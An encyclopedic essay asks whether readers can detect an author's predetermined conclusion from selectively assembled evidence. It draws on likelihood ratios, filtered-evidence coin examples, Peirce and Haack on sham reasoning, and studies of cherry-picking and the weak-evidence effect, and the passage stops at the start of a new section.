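# Can a conclusion fixed in advance be detected in the evidence assembled for it?

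## What it means for a conclusion to be fixed in advance

Some authors know their conclusion before they gather their evidence. A lawyer argues for a client, a historian may have a thesis to defend, and an engineer may work for a company that cannot start its plant until someone finds it safe. Such an author can collect true facts that favour the conclusion and leave out the rest. Logicians treat this as a fallacy of one-sidedness, or "cherry picking", and psychologists study a largely unwitting form of it as confirmation bias. Some philosophers use Charles Sanders Peirce's term "sham reasoning". People disagree about whether a reader can tell from the finished document that its author worked this way.

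Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, illustrated the problem with a parable in 2007. Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and exactly one of them contains a diamond. Some signs help to tell which. For example, boxes with diamonds carry a blue stamp more often than empty boxes do, and there is some reason to suspect that a shiny box never contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and B's owner bids more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with signs that favour B, such as its blue stamp, its lighter weight and the shininess of A, and leaves out whatever favours A. An inquirer who wants to know where the diamond is starts at the top of her sheet. She lists the signs on both boxes, works out what they jointly imply, and only then writes at the bottom that B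 has an 85% probability of containing the diamond.

The two sheets could look much alike. They differ in what the last line depends on. If the boxes had carried other signs, the inquirer would have written another number, whereas the arguer would have written "box B" for as long as B's owner was the higher bidder. His last line is therefore evidence about the bidding. (A little information about the diamond may leak through anyway, if owners who think they have the better case tend to bid more.)

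Yudkowsky meant this as a warning about one's own thinking. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting under the post, asked what a reader could count as evidence that an author had written the conclusion first. He noted that newspapers and academic journals do little to supply such evidence, and inferred that either it is hard to obtain or few readers want it. Another commenter proposed considering the author's track record, any incentive to lean one way, and the results of spot checks, in which the reader samples the evidence independently and compares it with the author's. The commenter trusted spot checks least, because the source used for the check may share the author's bias.

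A reader who has only the document cannot use any of these. Track record and incentive are facts about the author, and a spot check requires access to evidence that the author may have omitted.

### Fixed conclusions, evidence pools and selection rules

A *fixed conclusion* is a verdict that no finding made while gathering the evidence would have changed. An *advocate* is an author whose conclusion was fixed before the evidence came in, and an *inquirer* is one whose conclusion depended on the evidence. The idea is much older than the parable. The philosopher Haack (1995) explains Peirce's sham reasoning as making a case for "some conclusion fixed in advance". In her *We Pragmatists* (1997), an imaginary conversation built from quotations, Peirce describes a situation in which it is "the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be". Haack comes closest to the definition above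 in a book passage reproduced in Butterflies and Wheels' *Sham Inquiry*, where she says the sham reasoner's commitment is already "evidence- and argument-proof".

The definition depends on what an author would have written if the evidence had been different. This causes most of the difficulty in applying it, because a reader sees only the one document the author wrote, based on one body of evidence.

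Hanson's wording is about which line came first, which is a poor guide to whether the conclusion was fixed. A mathematician normally knows which theorem she is trying to prove, and an experimenter states the hypothesis before running a test that can still go against it. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to the parable, describes all ordinary thinking as starting from the conclusion: a person reaches a view by intuition, looks for a chain of reasoning to support it, then checks the chain and discards whatever is defective. On this account, bias does its harm at the checking stage, when the person stops too early, or looks for a replacement argument when the favoured conclusion loses one but doesn't do the same for the alternatives. That seems right, because someone who would drop the conclusion on finding a defect is still inquiring, even if she wrote it down first.

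A conclusion can also be partly fixed. The commenter who answered Hanson imagined an author who starts with a figure of 65, where an unbiased analysis would give 45, and lowers it to 55 in response to the evidence. Because the evidence changed his answer, he isn't an advocate under the strict definition, but his answer is still off by 10 in the direction of his original figure. Or a conclusion may become fixed partway through the work. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological experiments, Nickerson (1998) interprets them as showing that once people take a position, their main purpose becomes defending it, even if they had handled the evidence fairly until then. Such an author starts as an inquirer but becomes something close to an advocate.

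The *evidence pool* is all the relevant evidence the author had or could readily have found, including what the author left out. It matters because of the requirement of total evidence in logic. The Fallacy Files, a reference site on fallacies, illustrates this requirement with swans. Someone who has seen many white swans and one black one may conclude that most swans are white. If they leave out the black one, they can make "all swans are white" look like a sound inference, even though every sighting they report is true. The black swan is *counter-evidence*, meaning evidence in the pool that counts against the conclusion.

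The words "could readily have found" make the pool's boundary vague, but without them an author could keep counter-evidence out of the pool by not looking for it. Nickerson describes a study by Perkins, Farady and Bushey in which people offered few reasons against their own side of a controversial issue until the researchers explicitly asked for some. The participants were then able to produce them, so those reasons had been in the pool from the start.

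Deductive proof does not have this problem. If a conclusion follows from true premises, no further fact can undo it, whatever the prover hoped for. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post cited machine-checkable proof as a format that a hired arguer cannot corrupt, but added that it takes a lot of work even in mathematics. Briefs, histories and safety arguments rest mostly on inductive evidence, where omitting one item can change the conclusion.

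A *selection rule* is the rule, stated or not, that an author uses to choose which items from the pool go into the document. Every author needs one, since nobody can include everything. A rule such as "keep the ten most informative items" is innocent, but the arguer's rule is "keep it if it favours B". *Selective assembly* means choosing items because they favour the conclusion, even if each item is true.

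Authors seldom announce a rule of the second kind. The Fallacy Files quotes an exception, a 2002 interview with Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, about a prison for children that his team had inspected in Iraq four years earlier. Ritter called the scene horrific but declined to describe it, because people who wanted a war could use the description, and "right now I'm waging peace". He stated his selection rule openly, but that does not show that his conclusion was fixed in advance. He may have come to oppose the war after weighing everything, the prison included, and only then have decided to argue one side in public. Many honest inquirers write up their results this way, so their documents will share some features with an advocate's.

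Besides omitting evidence, the arguer might describe a sign in slanted terms, calling a box "suspiciously light" when it is merely lighter, or invent a stamp that isn't there. Writers on fallacies use "slanting" for both omission and loaded wording, so the two need to be distinguished. Invention is in principle the easiest to expose, because a reader can look for the false item on the box. To detect slanted description, a reader has to compare the author's words with the source. Omission leaves no item to check, and it remains open even to an arguer like the one imagined on Read the Sequences, who must by law make only true statements but need not tell everything.

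This may explain part of the disagreement over whether bias can be detected at all. In *Detecting Bias*, Walton (2012) holds that readers can learn to recognise definite indicators of bias in an argument. The Fallacy Files says that when news leaves out relevant information, the one-sidedness is "almost impossible to detect" for a reader who lacks other sources. Both could be correct if readers can see slanted wording on the page but not what was omitted. Walton's subject is also wider than conclusions fixed in advance, since an argument can lean to one side even if its author was open to changing their mind.

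Selection need not be deliberate either. Nickerson distinguishes the attorney or debater, who knowingly builds a one-sided case, from the person who does so without realizing it, and he uses "confirmation bias" mainly for the latter. He adds that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Francis Bacon described the unwitting version in 1620. He wrote that people who believe in omens and astrology notice the predictions that come true and overlook the failures, though the failures are more frequent, and he called the cause a "pernicious predetermination". An author who sincerely denies slanting the evidence may therefore be telling the truth about his intentions, even if his conclusion was as fixed as an attorney's. For this reason, the definitions above don't mention intent.

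### What a brief, a history and a safety case owe the reader

How much a fixed conclusion matters depends on what the author has agreed to do. A legal brief is the written argument that a lawyer submits to a court on behalf of one party. The lawyer argues an assigned side, and everybody involved knows it. The lawyer has certain duties of candour but does not have to give the court a balanced survey, because the other party's lawyer will argue the other side. The Fallacy Files does not count a trial attorney's one-sided case as a fallacy, because the jury hears both sides.

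Readers expect a historian, unlike a lawyer, to have examined the relevant documents, including the inconvenient ones, and to have based the conclusion on them. A historian who works like a lawyer therefore misleads readers even if every footnote is accurate. The Fallacy Files calls one-sidedness "a cardinal scholarly sin". Haack likewise objects to "advocacy research", which readers take for inquiry when its author was making a case.

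The *safety case* is harder to place. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as an aircraft or a chemical plant is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its readers rely on it as they would on an inquiry, since people may die if it is wrong. But the system can operate only if the case concludes that it is safe, and the organisation that writes or commissions the case usually wants the system to operate. An honest team that finds the system unsafe will fix it, restrict its use or abandon it, and will not normally publish a finished case that it is unsafe. Nearly every completed safety case therefore concludes that the system is safe, and a reader can learn very little from that conclusion about whether the writers were inquirers or advocates. A well-known example of a safety case that reached this conclusion and was wrong is the one for the British Nimrod, a military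 patrol aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire in flight and crashed in 2006.

### How much more probable is the document?

Hanson asked what would count as evidence. Probability theory measures this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of diamond boxes and 20% of empty boxes carry the blue stamp, the ratio is 3. A bidder who thought the chances were even before seeing a stamp on box B should now think B is three times as likely to hold the diamond as not, a probability of 75%. If 60% of empty boxes carried the stamp too, the ratio would be 1 and the bidder's estimate should not change. Nickerson calls an observation diagnostic to the degree that the ratio differs from 1.

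The same measure applies when the reader asks who wrote the list rather than where the diamond is. The reader estimates how many times more probable the list is if an advocate wrote it than if an inquirer did.

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{document} \mid \text{advocate})}{P(\text{document} \mid \text{inquirer})}$$

Suspicious readers tend to ask only whether an advocate would write such a document, and not whether an inquirer would write it too. Nickerson reports that people commonly make this mistake with evidence of all kinds, judging how well an observation fits the favoured hypothesis and neglecting how well it fits the alternative. An advocate would write a report that contains no counter-evidence, but so would an inquirer if all the evidence really did point one way.

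A dispute in psychology shows how a ratio can fall to about 1. In an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960, people learned that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and tried to discover it by proposing other triplets. Most seemed to propose only triplets that fitted their own guess, and psychologists took this as a sign that they were seeking confirmation. Wetherick objected in 1962 that the experimenter cannot tell from a triplet why somebody chose it. A person may offer 3-5-7 to confirm "numbers increasing by two" or to eliminate "even numbers in ascending order", and the experimenter sees the same triplet either way.

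Something similar is true of the stories authors tell about how they arrived at their views. In reply to Hanson, one reader pointed out that informal essays often do open with such a story (the author was working on one problem, noticed something odd, and looked into it). Such an opening is some evidence of inquiry if advocates rarely write one. Once advocates learn that readers like these openings, it becomes very weak evidence, because an advocate can easily write one.

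Even a ratio well above 1 is not enough to tell whether an advocate or an inquirer wrote the document, because the answer also depends on how common advocates are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advocates write 100 of a field's 1,000 reports and inquirers write the other 900, and that a reader assumes any report without counter-evidence was written by an advocate.

| | Written by advocates | Written by inquirers |
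|---|---|---|
| No counter-evidence in the report | 90 | 270 |
| Some counter-evidence in the report | 10 | 630 |

The mark appears in 90% of the advocates' reports and 30% of the inquirers', a ratio of 3. The reader accuses 360 authors, and 270 of these accusations are *false alarms*, cases of judging an inquirer's work to be an advocate's. The reader misses the 10 advocates who included an objection or two, and they may well be the more skilful ones.

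The reader could require more evidence before accusing anyone, such as the report also misdescribing at least one source. If 40 of the advocates' reports and 9 of the inquirers' meet both conditions, the ratio rises to 40 and most of the accusations are correct, 40 out of 49. But 60 advocates go undetected, up from 10. Which error is worse depends on the document. A false accusation can ruin a historian's reputation. For a safety case, a false accusation may add some months of review, while failing to detect an advocate can lead to deaths. For a brief, the reader has nothing to calculate because they already know that an advocate wrote it.

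## A list of true facts does not show how it was chosen

The rates used above for how often advocates and inquirers leave out counter-evidence, 90% and 30%, were made up, and a sceptic will say that no amount of close reading can replace them with real figures. The document contains the items that passed the author's selection rule, but it may not contain the rule.

Yudkowsky used a coin example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) to argue that a list of true facts does not show how it was chosen. Zack Davis worked out two of the cases in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019).

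### One sentence about ten flips

A coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Somebody who never makes a false statement flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. How likely is it now that the coin favours heads?

A heads-biased coin is twice as likely as a tails-biased one to land heads on any flip, and half as likely to land tails. So each head the listener learns about doubles the odds that the coin is heads-biased, and each tail halves them.

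Suppose the reporter decided beforehand to announce flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they showed. The listener learns that these three flips were heads but learns nothing about the other seven. The likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%.

Now suppose the reporter reports every head and no tails. The seven flips she leaves out must then have been tails. Three doublings and seven halvings give a ratio of 8/128, or 1/16, and the probability falls to 6%.

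Another reporter wants the coin to look biased toward heads but can report only three flips. Whenever there are at least three heads, she picks three of them at random to report. With either coin, she is equally likely to report any set of three flips, so the listener learns only that there were at least three heads.

$$\frac{P(\text{at least 3 heads} \mid \text{heads-biased})}{P(\text{at least 3 heads} \mid \text{tails-biased})} \approx \frac{0.9966}{0.7009} \approx 1.42$$

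The probability rises only from 50% to 59%. This result depends on her choosing at random which heads to name. If she always names the first three heads, then flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 must have been tails, and the ratio drops to 1/8.

| How the reporter chose the flips | Likelihood ratio for the heads-biased coin | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flips 4, 6 and 9 beforehand | 8 | 89% |
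| Picked three of the heads at random | 1.42 | 59% |
| Named the first three heads | 1/8 | 11% |
| Named every head and no tails | 1/16 | 6% |

The announcement is identical in every row. Davis points out that a listener who knows the reporter's rule is never misled. The reporter who names every head is as one-sided as possible, yet a listener who knows that rule can reconstruct all ten flips, which the first reporter's listener cannot do. Listeners are misled when they guess the rule wrong. Someone who mistakes the reporter in the last row for the one in the first will be 89% confident when the correct figure is 6%.

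### Why a large pool suits both sides

With ten flips, the reporter who needs three heads will fail to find them about 30% of the time if the coin favours tails. With twenty flips she fails less than 2% of the time, and the ratio for her announcement drops from 1.42 to 1.02. With a hundred flips she almost never fails, whichever coin it is, so the listener learns nothing about the coin from her three heads.

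The sceptic's general argument has the same form. A large, mixed pool of evidence contains true support for both the right answer and the wrong one, and a document has room for only part of the pool. An advocate for either side can therefore fill the document with true items. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it will land tails about 100 times, and someone who reports only those flips can persuade a trusting audience that it nearly always lands tails. The right answer normally has more support in the pool, but the audience can't count what the reporter left out.

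Simonsohn (2014), in *Posterior-Hacking*, recalls an experiment in which he and two colleagues deliberately produced a false result to show how easy it was. They "showed" that students became 1.4 years younger by listening to the song "When I'm Sixty-Four", and the result passed the usual test of statistical significance. To get it, they looked at the data before deciding whether to collect more, dropped one of the experimental conditions, and chose a convenient background variable to adjust for. Simonsohn adds that Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as in the coin example, are just as vulnerable to selective reporting.

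An author's hopes do not always spoil the evidence, though. *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!* compares an experimenter who planned to flip a coin six times with one who planned to flip until the first tail. Both get five heads and then a tail. A significance test treats the two differently because it considers results that could have occurred but didn't. But the probability of this exact sequence is *f*⁵(1 − *f*) under either plan, where *f* is the coin's chance of heads, so the likelihood ratio between the two coins above is 16 in both cases. An experimenter who badly wants heads and stops when it suits her does not change the ratio, provided she reports every flip.

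Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited* discusses an analysis of a selected subset of the chess player Hikaru Nakamura's results. Nakamura called the analysis cherry-picking. The analysts defended it by appealing to the likelihood principle, the rule that the evidence in a set of data lies entirely in how probable each hypothesis makes those data. Bayesian Spectacles replies that the principle does not justify selecting a subset, because leaving results out changes the probabilities being compared.

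Reporting only a conclusion can also hide how someone chose when to stop collecting evidence. In *informative stopping* (2020), Bob asks Alice to check at least 1,000 digits and say whether more are even or odd. Alice can get either answer by choosing how many digits to check. Bob could have prevented this by fixing the exact number.

### What the reader has actually learned

The requirement of total evidence, which the black swan illustrated, also applies to a reader of someone else's list. In *The Principle of Total Evidence*, Schurz (2024) says that a person's probability for a hypothesis should take account of all the relevant evidence available to that person, and traces this rule to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, among others.

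In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to follow the rule. He proved that using additional evidence can never lower the expected result, as long as the evidence takes practically no money or effort to obtain. Schurz illustrates this with an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 20%. An umbrella is worth 3 to a hiker if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, so on average it is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, and she should leave it at home. But if the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and the umbrella is worth 2.8 on average. A hiker who checks the barometer and packs accordingly does better on average than one who always or never packs an umbrella. But the philosopher Peter Fisher Epstein has devised examples in which he thinks the rule leads to mistaken conclusions, and Barrett and Sober (2020), in *The Requirement of Total Evidence*, answer the one they find most interesting.

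The reader of a selected list can't use the omitted items as evidence, but he can use the fact that this author reported the others. Yudkowsky says that when someone announces heads on the 4th flip, the listener should update on the announcement rather than as if he had seen the flip. That means asking how likely the speaker was to say this under each hypothesis, given the speaker's rule for choosing which flips to report.

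*Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen, 2012) discusses an older example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a large fish in a pond, using a net with holes too wide to hold a small one. He would have caught a large fish whether most fish in the pond were large or small, so the catch is not evidence for either possibility, though it may seem to suggest that most are large.

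The size of the holes clearly belongs in the calculation, but Kotzen shows that it is hard to say what else does. If the background information includes the fact that the net brought up a large fish, the catch is certain on every hypothesis, and by the same reasoning no catch could be evidence. Philosophers disagree about which facts the background should include. For the coin, the calculation works if the background includes the reporting rule but not the announcement, whose probability is being calculated.

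In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern use a puzzle to examine when a reader can safely ignore the rule used to choose the facts. Two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, will die, and each is equally likely to survive. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully says "*c*". Since only *a* and *b* are left as possible survivors, *a* may think that his chance of survival has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

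But if *a* is the survivor, the jailer could have named either of the others. Let *q* be the probability that he says "*c*" in that case. If *b* is the survivor, the jailer has to say "*c*". So *a*'s chance of survival after hearing "*c*" is *q*/(1 + *q*). This is still 1/3 if the jailer chooses by tossing a fair coin, zero if he avoids saying "*c*" whenever he can, and 1/2, the obvious answer, only if he says "*c*" whenever it would be true.

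Readers can safely take a report at face value only if it is equally probable in every situation in which it is true. The reporter who names every head breaks this condition. Her report that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads would also be true in many situations where other flips were heads, but in those situations she would have named the other flips too. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather rarely, so a reader who takes reported facts at face value will usually make some error.

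### When everyone selects in the same direction

Comparing several authors sometimes helps. Davis imagines a reporter called Helga who mentions heads more readily than other people. Her reports will differ from everybody else's, and a reader can allow for that. The comparison fails if the others follow the same rule about what to mention.

Davis's model of such a group has two political factions, the Blues and the Greens. Facts come from the roll of a three-sided die. A third of them are easy to use in support of the Blues, a third in support of the Greens, and a third, the grey ones, are of no use to either. No one in the model has to lie, and people in a Green city may report any roll they like, but someone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones is suspected of being a secret Blue and may lose friends or a promotion.

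Suppose that nine facts bear on a public decision, three of each colour. Green partisans report the green and grey facts and block the blue ones. The more conscientious residents report the same six and add one blue fact each, which is all they can afford. Since they don't all pick the same one, all nine facts enter the discussion, but people mention each blue fact only a third as often as each of the others. Davis measures the quality of the decision by entropy, which is highest when every fact gets equal attention. Perfectly even attention scores log₂ 9, or 3.17, and the partisans score log₂ 6, or 2.58. In the conscientious group, out of every 21 mentions, each green or grey fact gets three and each blue fact gets one:

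$$6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{7}\log_2 7 + 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{21}\log_2 21 \approx 3.03$$

Entropy measures how unevenly people spread their attention but does not reflect which side benefits, so this apparently small loss can understate the bias. One of Davis's readers doubted for a similar reason that entropy was the right measure of bias, since hiding three rolls of one colour is different from having three fewer rolls. A newcomer to the city who hears three green facts for every blue one, when the true proportion is equal, will be badly misled if he believes that people there report whatever they find. Davis asks readers to be sceptical of his made-up assumptions, and concedes that if he had unconsciously picked them to suit his conclusion, he would be guilty of the fault he describes.

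Another reader wondered whether comparing several Green newspapers would expose the pattern, because green facts would appear in all of them and blue facts only in some. He then saw two problems with this idea. Newspapers also differ in which minor local stories they carry, so a suspicious reader might mistake a story about rescuing kittens for one that favors the Blues. The papers might also all choose the same few blue facts, the ones least damaging to the Greens.

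Like Ritter, the conscientious residents may have weighed all the evidence before reporting only part of it. A reader who correctly noticed the shortage of blue facts in their reports would be mistaken to take the residents for advocates.

Davis's partial remedy is for people to tell each other what they are leaving out, when they can do so safely. In the coin example, the listener would then know which row of the table applies.

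### Reasoning about a rule nobody has stated

A listener who doesn't know the reporter's rule can still calculate a ratio by assigning a probability to each possible rule. Suppose the reporter either chose three flips before seeing the results, picked three of the heads at random, or named every head. A listener who starts out thinking these equally likely gets a ratio of about 1.3 from the announcement. One who is 90% sure of the first rule, and splits the rest equally between the other two, gets about 3.9. Both heard the same announcement, so the ratios differ only because the listeners started with different beliefs about the reporter.

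With real documents, it is hard even to list what else might have been said. Grünwald and Halpern describe a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is lost in the field and hears over the radio that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular part of it. To interpret this properly, she would need to know everything else headquarters might have said and in what circumstances, and she could hardly have listed all that before the message arrived. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for cases like these, where taking a report at face value gives the wrong answer and modelling how it was selected is problematic.

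Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, argues that the problem is also difficult in principle. His *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) is collected on LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* index page, which defines filtered evidence as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Demski imagines a listener who meets three conditions. The listener gives some probability to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a computer program could generate. He trusts the speaker never to say anything false. His beliefs are also minimally consistent, meaning that the probabilities he gives to a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.

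Suppose the speaker begins to recite theorems of arithmetic, and the listener becomes more than 50% confident that the speaker will eventually recite all of them and nothing else. Whatever the speaker says is true, so the listener must give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those he has not heard yet. To be consistent, he must then give every statement that arithmetic refutes a probability below 50%. These probabilities would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no computer program can do this for all such statements, so no program could compute the listener's beliefs.

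The argument holds even if the speaker is neither devious nor complicated. A short program could recite the theorems, and the listener might predict its next sentence correctly every time, but he still could not work out everything that follows from trusting it. This rules out a perfect general method for interpreting selected evidence. Some cases are still easy, as the coin example took only a few lines of arithmetic, and the proof doesn't apply to a listener who tolerates some inconsistency. Judy Benjamin's problem is probably more serious for someone reading a history or a safety case.

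### What a reader may know besides the list

The sceptical argument is strongest when the reader knows neither the pool of available evidence nor how mixed an honest selection from it would be. Readers often know something about one or the other. Davis thinks attentive people in the Green city could tell Blue partisans from truth-seekers fairly well, because they know the die has three colours. Similarly, a reader who knows how often honestly selected evidence conflicts can become suspicious when all the evidence presented agrees.

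Even the announcement about the coin gives a clue to the pool the flips were chosen from. If there was a 9th flip, there were at least nine, and the reporter left out at least six. This doesn't show why she left them out, since an inquirer who had chosen the same three flips beforehand would have left out the same ones. But the listener now knows to ask about the missing flips. Numbered test runs and dated letters can reveal omissions in a similar way. An author who removes the numbers removes the clue, though the remaining items may still have real value.

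A reader may also know that the author had little freedom to choose. *Deception by cherry picking* imagines 2,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads a third of the time. Someone who wants to mislead can easily pick out 100 tosses of which 70 were heads, since there will be more than 600 heads to choose from. If the 100 tosses have to be consecutive, the chance of finding any run with 70 or more heads is less than one in a billion, so a report of one would be strong evidence of a different coin even if it came from a known deceiver. The post conjectures that, in general, evidence should be discounted more heavily the longer it takes to describe which items the author picked. A consecutive run can be described by its starting point, but 100 scattered tosses have to be listed one by one. A historian's choice of letters from several archives is much closer to the scattered tosses, and few of his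 readers will know how many letters there were.

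## What a one-sided case is still worth

The arguer in the two-box parable would have written "box B" whatever the boxes looked like, so his last line is no evidence about the diamond. The lines above it can be evidence, because he could list a blue stamp only because box B had one, and he would have had little to write if B had no favourable signs. Some readers of the parable conclude that an advocate's case is usually worth something, because a convincing case is harder to build for a falsehood than for a truth. In likelihood-ratio terms, the case supports its conclusion whenever an advocate would more often manage to produce it if the conclusion were true than if it were false.

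Suppose a prosecutor in a murder trial, who made up her mind long ago, says that ten people saw Bob kill Joe, and she names them so that anyone can question them. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a prosecutor could find ten such witnesses in 90% of the cases where the accused is guilty and in 1% of the cases where he is innocent. Finding them is then 90 times as likely if Bob is guilty, so a juror who began at even odds should now be about 99% sure of his guilt. This holds even though the prosecutor would have argued for guilt anyway, because both percentages already assume a prosecutor who is trying as hard as she can. But if nobody could question the witnesses, a dishonest prosecutor could produce ten names in almost any case, and the ratio would drop from 90 towards 1.

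The juror also learns something if the witnesses never appear. The prosecutor would fail to find them in 10% of guilty cases and 99% of innocent ones, so the probability of guilt falls from 50% to about 9%. A commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* argues more generally that an arguer with a known strategy cannot, on average, shift a listener who understands the strategy towards his own side. He can only shift her towards the truth or, by staying silent, leave her where she was. The prosecutor wanted only a conviction, but she makes the juror better informed, since with the numbers above a juror who starts at 50% ends up on average at 90% when the accused is guilty and at 10% when he is innocent.

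Everything here depends on the 1%, the rate at which an advocate can build the same case for a falsehood. That rate can be far higher. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers a biased reporter who has tested a new algorithm many times and shows only one result. If the algorithm is no improvement at all, the chance that at least one of *N* independent tests passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance is

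$$1 - 0.95^{N}$$

If there is no real improvement and each independent test has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 5% for one test, 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred. Suppose a real improvement would pass each test half the time. A pass on a single test that the reporter had to publish is then 10 times as likely if the improvement is real as if it isn't. For the best of twenty tests, that ratio falls to about 1.6, and a pass on the best of a hundred is almost no evidence. Anyone convinced by one good result without asking how many tests were run is using a standard that false claims can easily meet.

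### When the best evidence is weak

Now suppose the prosecutor has no witnesses and tells the jury that Bob once got into a fight at school. If 30% of murderers and 20% of other people had such fights, the fight alone has a ratio of 1.5 and counts slightly towards guilt. But a prosecutor would use it as her main evidence only if she had nothing better. Suppose she finds nothing better in 5% of guilty cases and 90% of innocent ones, whether or not there was a fight. She then relies on a school fight in 1.5% of guilty cases (30% of 5%) and 18% of innocent ones (20% of 90%). The ratio is now 1/12, so the juror should become much more confident that Bob is innocent.

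The essayist Gwern sketched a general model of this in *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of notes he gave a confidence rating of "unlikely". In the model, each argument has a numerical quality score, and arguments for true claims tend to score somewhat higher than arguments for false ones. The listener hears only the best few arguments and knows only that the rest score below a certain value. Statisticians call data like the unheard arguments censored.

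The notes include a worked example by someone called nshepperd. Argument quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred on 1.05 if the claim is true and on 0.95 if it is false. An advocate presents his four best arguments, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are above both averages, and if he had picked them at random they would support the claim with a ratio of 2.34. But if these are his best, every argument he left out must score below 1.07. An argument has a 54% chance of doing so if the claim is true and a 73% chance if it is false. Each omitted argument therefore multiplies the ratio by about 0.74, and for an advocate who had *n* arguments to choose from,

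$$\text{likelihood ratio} \approx 2.34 \times 0.74^{\,n-4}$$

| Arguments the advocate had | Likelihood ratio for the claim | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (he presents them all) | 2.34 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.29 | 56% |
| 7 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 28% |

The same four arguments support the claim if the advocate had six to choose from and count against it if he had seven or more.

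Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, used a game to test whether people reason like this. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge, who has to say whether they average more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge one. The judge knows that one contestant earns a reward if the verdict is "longer" and the other if it is "shorter".

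Suppose the first contestant wants "longer" and shows a six-inch stick. If he chose it at random and all lengths are equally common, the other four should average five inches, so the expected average of all five is 5.2 inches. If he chose it because it is his longest, the other four lie between one and six inches and should average 3.5, so the expected average of all five is 4 inches.

Before they acted as judges, the 723 participants predicted which stick a contestant would show first. About two thirds expected the one that most helped the contestant's side. When they saw weak evidence, such as the six-inch stick, their average answer was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. The other third averaged 50.1. The experiment did not assign people to these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made.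 Still, most participants treated a weak best case as a bad sign, at least when they knew what the contestant wanted and exactly how many sticks he could choose from.

A poor case counts against its conclusion only to the extent that its author could have found a better one and would have used it, and readers of real documents are often unsure of both. In the discussion that Gwern recorded, he pointed out that nshepperd was assuming the advocate knows the good arguments, and asked what would follow if the advocate tended to offer bad ones. Another participant observed that people like to start with the arguments they feel attached to, which are not always the strongest. Barnett and colleagues cite related work on faint praise. For example, a reference that says only that James has very good handwriting counts against him if the referee knows him well, but not if the referee has barely met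 him. Barnett and colleagues also suggest that a shrewd persuader may hold back the strongest evidence to seem neutral.

### Conclusions that can still lose

If a one-sided case can be good evidence, starting from a conclusion can't be a fault in itself. A commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* describes facing an important decision that events would probably never prove right or wrong. The commenter picked one of two options more or less at random and spent hours defending it in imaginary arguments with family, friends and colleagues. This was exhausting, while the other option was easier to defend and some of the arguments for it were compelling, so the commenter switched. The conclusion came first but wasn't fixed, because the commenter was willing to drop it when it proved hard to defend.

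Scientists often start with a hypothesis in the same way. Barnett and colleagues registered their study in advance, and their theory implied that weak evidence should backfire only among people who expected the strongest stick. If it had backfired equally among people who did not, the prediction would have failed.

Peirce made a similar distinction between scientists and sham reasoners. In a passage reprinted in Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on “Sham Reasoning”* (2024), he says that scientists must surrender to experiment "in advance of knowing what its decisions may be". Sham reasoners look at what conclusions a method will lead to before deciding whether to adopt it. Peirce thought people learned this habit from reasoning about conduct, where he accepted that some caution was natural, since someone who follows an argument wherever it leads may end up doing something terrible. He objected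 to bringing that caution into science. A sham reasoner can also select methods as well as facts, switching to another statistical test or school of interpretation when one gives an unwelcome answer.

Haack (Partisan Review, 1997) distinguishes sham reasoners, who are committed to the conclusion they argue for, from fake reasoners, who don't care whether their conclusion is true and argue for it to advance themselves. The arguer in the parable is close to a fake reasoner, since he would have argued for box A if its owner had paid more. A sham reasoner would have argued for box B even without a fee. Both are advocates in the sense used here, but someone looking for financial motives could catch the fake reasoner and miss the sham one.

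Haack says both kinds of reasoner avoid looking closely at contrary evidence, play down its importance and contort themselves to explain it away. Yet she accepts that either may find the truth and good evidence for it, because devotion to a cause and desire for a reputation make people work hard. But their ingenuity also helps them hide unfavourable evidence. Honest inquirers reach false conclusions too, she adds on a page headed *From Metaphysics to Language Philosophy* (1997), but they don't suppress awkward evidence, so even their failures don't hinder others. She concedes that real people have mixed motives and don't fit neatly into any of these types.

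### The inquirer who has become convinced

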